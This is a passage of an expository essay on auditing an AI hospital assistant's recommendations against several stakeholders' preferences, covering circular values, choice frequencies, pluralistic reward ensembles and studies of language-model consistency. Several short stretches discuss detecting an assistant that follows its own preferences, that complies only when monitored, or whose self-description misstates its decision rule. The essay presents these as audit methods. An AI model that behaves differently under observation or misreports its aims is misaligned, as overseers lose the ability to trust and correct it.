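If stakeholders hold circular values, a record can also pass an audit even though no rankings could explain it. Suppose the test is that nobody may end up worse off than before. The assistant that moved a patient from A to C, then to B, then back to A fails this test under any set of rankings. But if everyone prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, every move was an improvement. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, use a single chooser with the same kind of circle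 to show that allowing intransitive values weakens the test. They also prove that forbidding circles of strict preference restores its full strength, and that requiring a complete ranking as well doesn't make it stricter.

### When one person holds the circle

Now suppose there are only two stakeholders. The patient ranks the plans A, B, C, D from best to worst. The clinician prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ranks D last. They disagree only about A and C.

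| Menu | Patient's favourite | Clinician's favourite | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A |
| B, C | B | B | B |
| A, C | A | C | A, C |
| A, B, C | A | None | A |

C passes when the only alternative is A. Adding B makes C fail because both people prefer B to C, even though B fails too. A hospital could therefore stop the assistant from recommending C by listing a plan that nobody would choose.

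These are the same choices as in the earlier example of a record that breaks Aizerman's condition, so no list of complete rankings can reproduce them. An auditor who had only the record and assumed that every stakeholder had a ranking would conclude that the assistant didn't follow the unanimity rule, even though it did on every menu.

An auditor who allows for intransitive values can still reject most records, because an assistant that always accepts at least one plan must satisfy Chernoff's condition and expansion. With three plans, 25 of the 189 possible full-set records satisfy both. With four plans, 543 of about 26 million do.

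But she can no longer show that the assistant serves more than two people. Given any record that satisfies those two conditions, we can invent two people who share every preference in the unanimity relation and disagree about every other pair. Their preferences may form cycles, which is now allowed. The six-option record with full and budget plans, which needed three complete rankings, needs only two such people, even if both must compare every pair.

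### Four repairs

An auditor can change the circular answers before using them, or change the rule that turns them into a verdict. Here is what each repair would accept from the menu of A, B and C:

| Repair | Everyone holds the circle | Only the clinician holds it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A |
| Use the nearest ranking | One, two or all three plans | A, A and B, or A and C |
| Treat A, B and C as tied | All three | A or all three, depending on the rule for ties |
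| Withdraw an answer to meet Suzumura consistency | One, two or all three plans | A, A and B, or A and C |
| Break circles on each menu | All three, under the two rules below | A or all three, depending on the rule |

The *nearest ranking* is the one that reverses the fewest answers. The ward's three original rankings tie for nearest, as they did for the assistant's circular record. If the auditor gives everyone the ranking that starts with A, only A passes, but all three plans pass if she gives each person a different ranking, even though these people agree about everything. She shouldn't settle the tie herself, because she would be deciding which plans pass.

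The nearest ranking may not be what the person would choose on reflection. If the patient added up her scores instead of counting the criteria each plan wins, A would get 16, B 21 and C 15. Her ranking would then be B, A, C, which reverses two of her original answers. The nearest-ranking method would never produce it, because a nearest ranking reverses only one.

Treating the three plans as tied avoids favouring any of them, but it discards the stakeholder's answers to all three pairwise comparisons. If only the clinician has circular preferences, the result depends on the rule for ties. Under Pareto efficiency, only the patient's favourite passes, even when the menu is just A and C and the clinician clearly prefers C. Under unanimity, B passes even though the clinician and the patient both prefer A to B.

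*Suzumura consistency*, which Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, is a weaker requirement than transitivity. A person's preferences are consistent if, whenever she considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next, she doesn't strictly prefer the last option to the first. This forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference, but it allows gaps, so someone can prefer A to B and B to C without having compared A and C.

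Bossert and Suzumura explain that this is the weakest condition that guarantees that someone's comparisons can be extended to a complete ranking, possibly with ties, without contradicting any of them. The comparisons must therefore meet this condition before an auditor can fill in a form by transitivity. It is also exactly the condition that protects a person from a money pump, if she trades only for options she considers at least as good as her own.

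For someone who has compared every pair, consistency is the same as transitivity, so the clinician has to either reverse or withdraw an answer. Suppose she withdraws her preference for C over A. Her remaining answers are consistent, but the unanimity relation doesn't change, because she and the patient already disagreed about A and C. The audit still accepts C when the options are A and C but not when B is added, so it still breaks Aizerman's condition. To fix that, the auditor must also extend the clinician's answers by transitivity. This puts A above C, the opposite of what she originally said, so the auditor should ask her before doing it.

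Consistency also depends on how the form records indecision. The patient described earlier prefers A⁺ to A but can't choose between either of them and B. If the form records her indecision as ties, her answers are inconsistent, because A is tied with B and B with A⁺, yet she prefers A⁺ to A. Her answers are consistent if the form records two gaps instead.

The remaining repair leaves everyone's answers unchanged and uses a choice rule that doesn't need a transitive relation. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) describes several voting rules that ignore some of the comparisons forming circles on each menu, then accept every option that loses none of the remaining comparisons. The *top cycle* ignores every comparison that lies on a circle. *Split cycle* ignores only those with the smallest majority in each circle. *Two-stage majoritarian choice* decides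 which comparison to ignore by using a fixed order of the options, which somebody has to set.

If every stakeholder prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three comparisons have equal support, so the top cycle and split cycle rules ignore them all and accept A, B and C. The rules ignore comparisons only on menus where they conflict, so when the menu is just A and B, both rules accept only A. This breaks Chernoff's condition, because B is acceptable among the three plans but not against A alone. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, use the same pattern of choices to show that a record can break this condition and still be orderly in another way. Removing rejected options never changes which options are accepted, so an auditor can still use that as a spot check.

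Top cycle and split cycle give different results if only the clinician's preferences are circular. She and the patient disagree about A and C, and top cycle counts this tie as a link in both directions. That completes a circle, so the rule accepts all three plans. Split cycle ignores only the tie, which has the least support, and accepts only A. Neither rule makes the record fit a list of complete rankings. The hospital should choose the rule before anyone sees the record, since the choice decides whether B and C pass.

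### How stable people's judgements are

Going back to a stakeholder to resolve a circle works best if her judgements are fairly stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) tested how stable people's judgements are about who should receive a kidney. In each of up to five sessions, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in eight features, including years of life gained, number of child dependants and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

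On average, participants gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were more evenly balanced. Two answers from the same person about the same pair would conflict more often than these rates suggest. If someone gives their less common answer 20% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ about 32% of the time.

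People changed their answers more often on pairs that were hard by their own standards, and when they relied on more features, so the changes were not purely random. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability. The 147 who were more stable on both tended to simplify their decisions over time, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 who were less stable on both kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. In three of four tests, the models' errors for this group also grew with time after training. An assistant trained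 on early answers from someone in this group could soon be out of date.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an auditor with two conflicting forms from the same stakeholder should follow a change that reflects better judgement, but not one caused by fatigue or distraction. The auditor often can't tell which it was from the choices alone. A stakeholder who starts to rely on a single feature may be tired, in which case the earlier form is the better standard, or may have worked out what she cares about, in which case the later one is. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

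People's answers to easy comparisons are much more stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier, smaller studies in which people answered questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, their answers to three pairs on which almost everyone agreed were at least 99% stable. When asked to confirm each choice, participants in that study changed it less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair, so few of their inconsistent answers can have been slips they noticed immediately.

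This helps an audit that looks only for dominated options, since it relies on comparisons where everyone agrees. Suppose all three people on the ward normally prefer A to D, and each gives her usual answer 99% of the time. The forms will show their agreement in 97% of audits. If each gave her usual answer only 80% of the time, the forms would show it in just 51%, and D would pass on the menu of A and D in the rest. Counts of how each person fared are less reliable, because they also depend on the pairs where people disagree. Both studies used hypothetical patients and sessions only days apart, and Keswani and colleagues note that medical professionals might answer differently from the laypeople they tested.

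Repeating the same form won't reveal which answers depend on how the auditor asks. *Moral Preference Reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. When people judged two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they saw the two acts together, they rated the indirect killing as worse. An auditor who asks people to score each plan separately could therefore get a different ranking from one who asks them to compare plans. Using both methods, on more than one day, would show which verdicts depend on the method.

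### Mistakes or reasons

People who regard circular values as mistakes often point to the money pump. In Raiffa's story, an estate agent charges Mr Jones a small premium to exchange A for C, C for B and then B for A, so Mr Jones pays three times and ends up with A again. Arrow wanted transitivity for the related reason that it makes the final choice independent of the path to it.

The patient's scores suggest a more specific mistake, which is counting the criteria each plan wins and ignoring the margins. She prefers A to B because A scores one point higher on two criteria, but B scores seven points higher on speed. She may change her answer once she sees the scores side by side. But she may also object to adding up the scores, because that assumes a point of privacy is worth as much as a point of speed.

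Other theories let an option's value depend on what it is compared with. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe them using a function v(x, y), which measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. If each option had a fixed value u, then v(x, y) would be u(x) − u(y), which can't be positive for all three preferences in a circle. In regret theory, all three can be positive because v also depends on how a person would feel about missing the other option. The patient might prefer C to A because A's slow discharge would bother her most if she had turned down a faster plan.

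Brandt and Harrenstein take a position between these views. Like Kalai and colleagues, they think a better description of the options can sometimes remove an apparent inconsistency. For example, we could treat "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" as different options. But if we did this for every pair, no two comparisons would have an option in common, and nobody's answers could be intransitive. The patient therefore needs to say what makes C different when A is the alternative.

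An auditor can show a stakeholder that her three answers form a circle and ask whether she wants to change one. If she gives a reason for keeping all three, the auditor has no good grounds for calling them errors, but using them as the standard for one patient's care would still cause trouble. Suppose everyone on the ward ranked the plans in the same circle, and an assistant had to choose the unanimously preferred plan from every pair. It would keep switching the patient from one plan to the next for as long as it was offered those pairs, and every switch would pass the audit.

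## Choices that vary from run to run

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the hospital assistant may recommend plan A on one run and plan B on the next, even if nothing else has changed. An auditor who runs each menu many times gets a table of frequencies instead of a list of choices. Suppose that on the full menu the assistant recommends A in 50% of runs, B in 30%, and C and D in 10% each.

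The *Luce rule*, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, is a simple model of such frequencies. It gives each option x a positive score u(x), and the probability of choosing x from menu S is its share of the menu's total score:

P(x, S) = u(x) / Σ u(y), summing over every option y in S.

Scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1 would explain the assistant's frequencies. If plan A is unavailable, the other scores add up to 5, so the Luce rule predicts 60% for B and 20% each for C and D. B is three times as likely as C on both menus, because removing one option never changes the ratio between two others. (This is a third property with the name Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives.) On menus of two options, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models, with u(x) = exp(r(x)).

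### Separating the patient's preferences from the system's own

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses changes in the ratios between options to work out whether an AI system is following a person's preferences or its own. His *Luce Alignment Model* has one human, with scores u, and a system with its own scores v. On each run, the system follows the human's Luce rule with probability α and its own with probability 1 − α:

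P(x, S) = α · u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σ v(y).

Suleymanov calls α the system's *compliance* and the similarity between u and v its *alignment*. Here is his worked example, with the patient as the human and plans A, B and C as the options. The auditor observes how often the assistant chooses each plan and how often the patient does, and must infer the last column.

| Menu | Assistant | Patient | Assistant's own rule |
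|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| A, B | 7/15, 8/15 | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| A, C | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| B, C | 8/15, 7/15 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 3/5 |

When C is available, the assistant chooses A and B equally often, but without C the ratio is 7 to 8. In this model, such a change implies that u and v differ and that the assistant follows each of them some of the time. To find α, the auditor picks two plans x and y and two menus S and T that contain both. If p stands for the assistant's frequencies and h for the patient's, then

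α = [p(x,S)·p(y,T) − p(y,S)·p(x,T)] / [p(x,S)·h(y,T) + h(x,S)·p(y,T) − p(x,T)·h(y,S) − h(x,T)·p(y,S)].

The numerator is zero if the assistant's ratio of x to y is the same on both menus. For A and B on the menus of three and two, the formula gives (1/45) / (2/45), so α is 1/2. The auditor then subtracts half of the patient's frequencies from the assistant's and doubles the remainder to get the last column. That column corresponds to scores of 1, 2 and 3, whereas the patient's scores are 3, 2 and 1. The assistant looks impartial on the menu of three, but in half its runs it follows the reverse of the patient's ranking.

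The auditor can use the same formula to test the model, because every pair whose ratio changes must give the same α if the model is correct. In this example, B and C also give 1/2. The ratio of A to C doesn't change, so it provides no estimate.

Suleymanov's results assume the probabilities are known, but an auditor would need many runs to estimate them. The assistant chooses A over B 46.7% of the time, and with 1,000 runs the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the auditor observed 48%, she would calculate an α of 0.4, and if she observed 50%, she would calculate an α of zero.

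If the assistant's choice frequencies match the patient's exactly, the auditor can't tell whether it shares the patient's preferences or defers to them. If the assistant later becomes slightly less compliant, the change does little harm if its own preferences match the patient's, but could do a lot if they are the opposite.

### When the auditor sees only the system's choices

Without the patient's own choices, the auditor can't tell which scores are the patient's, because swapping the two sets of scores, u and v, along with their weights, α and 1 − α, produces the same choice frequencies. But Suleymanov proves that with four or more options, the auditor can still recover both sets of scores and their weights, except in rare special cases.

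In his example, u is 1, 2, 4 and 5, v is 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and α is 3/4. The auditor sets A's score to 1 under both rules. The frequencies then give a cubic equation for B's score with solutions of 2, 0.8 and about 1.34, two of which are B's true scores. The weights must be 75% and 25% if the true scores are 2 and 0.8, or about 59% and 41% if they are 2 and 1.34. The remaining pair would need a negative weight. The equations for C and D also allow 75% and 25% but not 59% and 41%, so the auditor keeps 2 and 0.8. She learns that the two rules rank the plans in opposite orders, but not whether the system complies 75% or 25% of the time.

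Suleymanov suggests comparing a system's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in the field, to detect whether it defers to people only when someone is monitoring it. To make this comparison, the auditor has to know which of the recovered scores are the human's, perhaps by matching them to the laboratory scores.

All of this assumes exactly two Luce rules, mixed in the same proportions on every menu. An assistant that combined the patient's preferences with the clinician's would also change its ratios, and the clinician's scores would appear in the model as the assistant's own. One person's choices can also break the Luce rule. Suppose a patient chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, and the hospital then lists A twice, once with morning visits and once with afternoon visits. If she doesn't care when the visits are, she will still choose B half the time, although the Luce rule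 predicts a third. An auditor who saw only the choices of an assistant that copied her perfectly might conclude that the assistant had preferences of its own.

### Frequencies from a population of rankings

A supplier might instead claim that the assistant picks a stakeholder at random on each run and follows that stakeholder's complete ranking. This claim rules out more behavior than the claim that every choice has an owner, because the chance of picking each stakeholder can't depend on the menu.

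If the assistant picks the patient, the clinician and the manager equally often, it chooses A over B in two thirds of runs, B over C in two thirds, and C over A in two thirds. Any complete ranking contains one or two of these three comparisons, since containing all or none of them would make it circular. For any population of complete rankings, therefore,

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

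The ward's total is exactly 2, so every ranking the assistant follows must contain two of the comparisons. With D last, only the patient's, the clinician's and the manager's rankings do, and they fit the frequencies only if the assistant follows each equally often. If the supplier's claim is true, the auditor can recover all three rankings from the pairwise comparisons, although she can't tell how many people hold each one. This case is unusual. If each frequency were 60%, many different mixtures of rankings would fit.

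The next table shows frequencies that no population of complete rankings can produce. It describes an assistant that repeats the circular record on every run, so the total is 3.

| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | – | 100% |
| C | 100% | 0% | – |

*Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024) uses this example and explains that, with up to five options, complete rankings can account for a table if and only if every set of three options satisfies the inequality above. With six or more, some tables satisfy the inequality for every set of three, but complete rankings still can't account for them. For more than 60 years, researchers have looked for a concise general test without finding one.

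Partial rankings can explain any table if people may answer either way about pairs they leave unranked. For each pair, the share of people who rank x above y then cannot exceed how often the AI chooses x over y, and likewise for y over x. A single person who ranks nothing always meets this condition.

Totschnig and colleagues make the explanation informative by limiting each ranking's *width*, the size of the largest group of options in which no two are ranked against each other. A complete ranking has width one, and a ranking that compares none of four plans has width four. The researchers measure a table's departure from rationality by the smallest width that can explain it. For the circular table that width is two, because one person who ranks A above B and leaves C unranked could make all of its choices. This explanation is generous, since her ranking gives her no reason to choose B over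 C every time and C over A every time.

When every frequency is 0% or 100%, the smallest width is the smallest number of groups the auditor can sort the options into without any group containing a circle. Here she could put A and B in one group and C in another. Deciding whether a given width is enough is NP-complete even for these simple tables.

### Disagreement, difficulty and chance

Suppose the auditor pools answers from many patients and finds that 60% chose A over B. Each patient may choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% may always choose A and the rest always B. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, tests whether a table of pooled answers reflects disagreement between people, difficulty in comparing particular options, or both.

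The basic model places each person's options on a single scale, and the further apart two options are, the more consistently she chooses between them. If she chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. If the model allows some pairs to be harder to compare than others, she need only choose A over C at least half the time.

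In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The basic model would need at least 84% for the last pair. One explanation is that people find it harder to compare chocolate with fruit. Si shows that a mixture of fixed rankings explains the numbers equally well:

| Share of people | First | Second | Last |
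|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

With three options, the test uses the same total as before, P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A). Disagreement alone can explain the frequencies if the total is between 1 and 2. Difficulty alone can explain them if the majority choices don't form a circle. The two together can explain them if the total is anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

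| A over B | B over C | A over C | Total | Disagreement alone | Difficulty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.81 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.2 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | no | no |

Disagreement can't explain the second row. If 90% of people rank A above B and 90% rank B above C, at least 80% must do both, and so rank A above C.

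If the auditor assumes that everyone finds the same pair hardest to compare, she can sometimes work out which pair it is. She counts one pair twice in the total, and if that pair is the hardest, the result must be between 1 and 3. For the second row, counting A and C twice gives 2.6, but counting either of the other pairs twice gives 3.1, so A and C must be the hardest pair. Clearer information about those two plans might help people choose between them.

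Small samples can push a total over the limit by chance. If the auditor has 100 independent answers for each pair and the total is 2.06, the standard error is about 0.08, so the excess is weak evidence. With 10,000 answers per pair, the same total would be strong evidence that disagreement alone doesn't explain the answers. For larger tables, Si measures the distance between the observed frequencies and the nearest table that the model can explain, then uses resampled data to estimate how large that distance could be by chance. The usual bootstrap, which recalculates the distance for each resample, can be unreliable because the set of explainable tables has edges and corners. Si uses a modified version that controls the false alarm rate in large samples.

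The test allows people to answer different questions, and to give the same answer when they see a question twice. However, the questions people get must not depend on their preferences. A hospital log would probably fail this requirement, because staff tend to offer patients the plans that suit them.

Si applied the test to the snack experiment and to another in which people judged how similar images were. In both, disagreement alone explained more of the real data than difficulty alone. It also ruled out more of the randomly generated data, so its better fit wasn't merely due to greater flexibility. An auditor who can run the assistant can also separate the explanations by entering only the patient's form and running every pair many times. If the frequencies still violate the basic model, disagreement between stakeholders can't be the reason.

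### Unanimity about frequencies

The Luce rule gives every option some chance of being chosen. An assistant that follows it will occasionally recommend D even if all three people give D their lowest score, so it will almost certainly fail the dominated-choice test on a long record.

In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) propose a unanimity condition for choice frequencies. If everyone would choose x from a menu more often than y, the planner (here, the assistant) must do so too. The planner's probabilities must also satisfy any other linear inequality that everyone's probabilities satisfy. For example, if the patient, the clinician and the manager would choose D from the full menu 2%, 5% and 8% of the time, the assistant must choose it between 2% and 8% of the time.

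On a single menu, the condition holds exactly when the assistant's probabilities are a weighted average of the stakeholders'. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that if the condition holds on every menu, including menus of lotteries over the options, then the same weights fit every menu. Their proof assumes that each person's preferences vary at random and almost never produce ties. An auditor who has tested only the eleven menus of definite plans can't conclude this, because the assistant might favour the patient on one menu and the manager on another.

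Choosing whatever has the highest average utility can violate the condition. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large group prefer option a to option b, and each person gains or loses one point if the planner chooses a. Option a has the higher average utility, so a planner who maximises it always chooses a. But both groups choose b at least 10% of the time, so the planner should as well. An equal mixture of the groups would choose option a 60% of the time. If people in the second group cared three times as much, option b would have the higher average utility, but the mixture would stay the same. Choice data can't show whether they care that much.

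The condition has drawbacks for a hospital. Suppose the patient would choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the manager would choose C 90% of the time and B 10%. If these are the only two stakeholders, the assistant must choose B exactly 10% of the time, even if both people consider it a good compromise. An assistant that always gave the same recommendation would not meet the condition, although patients with the same diagnosis might reasonably expect the same advice.

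### Reward functions in proportion to people

Developers could build a similar mixture into training by keeping several reward functions instead of one. In Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, two of three people rank the options A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. A single reward function that ranks them A, B, C loses the third person's preference. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, can keep it if weighted two thirds and one third.

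*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of weighted reward functions an *ensemble*. An ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. It is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between that weight and that share is at most ε. Developers can train one language model per reward function and, for each request, pick one of the models at random according to the weights.

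If a reward function can represent each person's preferences, a perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, because developers could give each person their own function. For one prompt with m possible responses, they need at most one function per pair of responses plus one more, or seven for four discharge plans. But finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, even if the developers know exactly what share of people prefer each response in every pair. A fast method for finding one could also be used to determine which tables of frequencies can come from complete rankings, and to quickly solve other problems for which no fast method is known.

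The number of functions needed for approximate calibration is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of people. If developers draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared gap is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 functions achieves an ε of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

An ensemble might include a function that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is loose. For removal to add at most ten percentage points to the typical gap, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than eleven times as often as the best possible function does. If the best possible function disagrees with a random person on 10% of pairs, no function can meet that definition, because it would have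 to disagree on more than 110% of pairs.

Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, fitting each new model to the error left by the earlier ones. Ensembles of two to four models matched the observed shares better than any single reward function that always picks the same response from a given pair. They did not compare the ensembles with a single Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are used as estimates of the shares, which would have been a harder test.

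Developers can't treat the functions in an ensemble as real groups of people, because many different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. If people split evenly on every pair among plans A, B and C, half of them might rank the plans A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so B is the favourite of half of them. Ensembles that match these two populations are both perfectly calibrated. But if the assistant follows one function at random when choosing among all three plans, it never recommends B under the first ensemble and recommends it half the time under the second.

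## What tests of language models have found

Most revealed-preference tests of language models check whether one set of preferences could explain a model's choices, not whether those choices respect several people's rankings. Auditors can still use them to learn how consistent a model is before it has to serve a patient, a clinician and a manager.

### The same five questions, 161 times

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, put five moral questions to 39 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. The questions were whether it is acceptable to:

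- withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
- use personal data without consent for a large social benefit
- risk harming a few people to save many
- restrict people's autonomy for the general welfare

The models answered on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers date from October 2024, so the models are several generations old.

In the first round, a model could give any five ratings. In each of the other 160 rounds, it had to pick from 100 sets of ratings that all fitted a budget of 12 points. For example, if each rating point on the first question used two points of the budget and each rating point on the others used one, a model could choose ratings of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Other rounds changed these amounts, or counted some ratings down from 5 instead of up from 0, so the models faced many different trade-offs among the same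 questions.

Seror counts a chosen set of ratings as preferred to every set that would have used no more of the budget, and looks for contradictions much as Richter's test does. If he finds any, he shrinks the budget used in these comparisons until the contradictions disappear. The model's score is the share of the budget that remains, so a fully consistent model scores 1. The highest score was 0.417, from a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

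The scores were low partly because the 100 options were a random sample. If the sample left out the option a model would have preferred, even a consistent model could contradict itself. Seror therefore compared each score with those of 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same options. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of their simulations. About two would have done so by luck, so some of the models were probably more consistent than chance, but 30 didn't beat even 90%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters passed at the 95% level, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion failed.

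For the seven models that passed, Seror estimated an ideal rating on each question and how much weight the model gave to reaching it. The ideals ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. He reads this as moral neutrality, but random answers would also tend to average near the midpoint, because the rounds counted up from 0 about as often as down from 5.

Seror then measured how similar the seven models were. In each of 500 runs, a program drew 20 rounds from each model and sorted the models into groups whose combined answers one set of preferences could roughly explain. Depending on the pair, two models landed in the same group in 24% to 48% of runs. The average in the published table is about 35%, although the text gives 30%. Seror takes this as evidence of a shared moral core. But the threshold for "roughly" was a score of only 0.333, so it would help to know how often random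 answers end up in the same group.

### The costs behind a diagnosis

Medical decisions depend on the decision-maker's beliefs and preferences. A model that diagnoses a disease on weak evidence may assign the disease a high probability, or it may give great weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the two by asking each model for the probability of disease and, in a separate prompt, for a decision.

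They tested GPT-5 Thinking at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In each case the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers assume that it weighs three costs, for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. Suppose these are 1, 5 and 0.5. The expected costs then depend on the probability of disease:

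| Probability of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Rule out |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.50 | Diagnose |

Real choices are less regular, so the researchers assume that the model takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(−expected loss), a Luce rule in which actions with lower expected loss have higher scores. They then find the three losses that make the model's actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the losses are meaningful, such as how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

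To measure coherence, they counted how often a model's decision was the cheapest one given its own probability and the fitted costs. They repeated the count with the costs that the model said it would use, and again after telling the model the true probability and refitting the costs:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
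| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

Choosing among the three actions at random would match a third of the time, so the models were fairly coherent. But in some domains, some models deferred in almost every case, and a model that always defers is easy to fit because a very low penalty for deferring explains all its choices. On the ward, such an assistant would look consistent while leaving every decision to the clinician.

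The fitted costs also depend on the probabilities the models reported. The researchers tested how sensitive the costs were to these probabilities by adding random errors that shifted them by about 10% on average. The typical cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%.

### Why a model's own account isn't enough

Asking the assistant how it weighs the patient's wishes against the manager's would be quicker, but the first column of the table shows that its answer can be a poor guide to its decisions. At minimal reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs predicted fewer of its decisions than random guessing would have. Asking about a specific case instead of the domain in general barely helped, and for DeepSeek R1 the match fell from 41% to 32%. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions, but that can't explain why GPT-5's stated costs did worse than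 chance.

The models often rated a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. A model that can't defer should diagnose whenever the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. Suppose a model states a ratio of ten, which gives a threshold of about 9%, but its choices follow a ratio of five, which gives about 17%. It won't diagnose a patient with a 12% chance of disease, though an auditor who relied on the stated ratio would expect it to.

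Seror's survey shows a similar gap. In the unrestricted round, the smallest Llama model answered 0 (strong disagreement) to all five questions, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. This is weaker evidence, because random answers would give similar estimates.

An assistant's description of its aims is a separate output from its recommendation, and nothing in the system guarantees that the two are consistent. An auditor can use the description to decide what to test, for instance whether the assistant favours whoever has most at stake, but can only find out whether the description is accurate by checking it against the assistant's choices.

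### Asking a model to adopt someone's objective

A hospital might try to make an assistant follow a patient's priorities by writing them into its instructions. Yamin and colleagues tested this approach by telling models how to weigh missed diseases, false alarms and deferrals, then re-estimating those weights from the models' new decisions. The ratios between the weights usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either reasoning level. The models had more trouble adjusting the weight of missed diseases relative to false alarms than the weight of deferrals.

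The researchers also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve, measured by the requested costs, if the model fully adopted those costs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when the predictions used the costs each model had actually adopted. So the models fell short mostly because they adopted the wrong costs, and less because their decisions had stopped following any costs at all.

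Giving the models the true probability of disease should have changed only their beliefs, but it also made them more willing to commit to a diagnosis, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. Giving them back their own probability estimates had a similar effect. A hospital that adds a risk score to the assistant's prompt may therefore change whose priorities the assistant follows, and should repeat the audit afterwards.

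### Circular choices

Newer models seem to contradict themselves less. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to choose one of two tasks and then start on it. One experiment gave each model 900 pairs of Quora-style questions, and another gave it 720 pairs of professional tasks.

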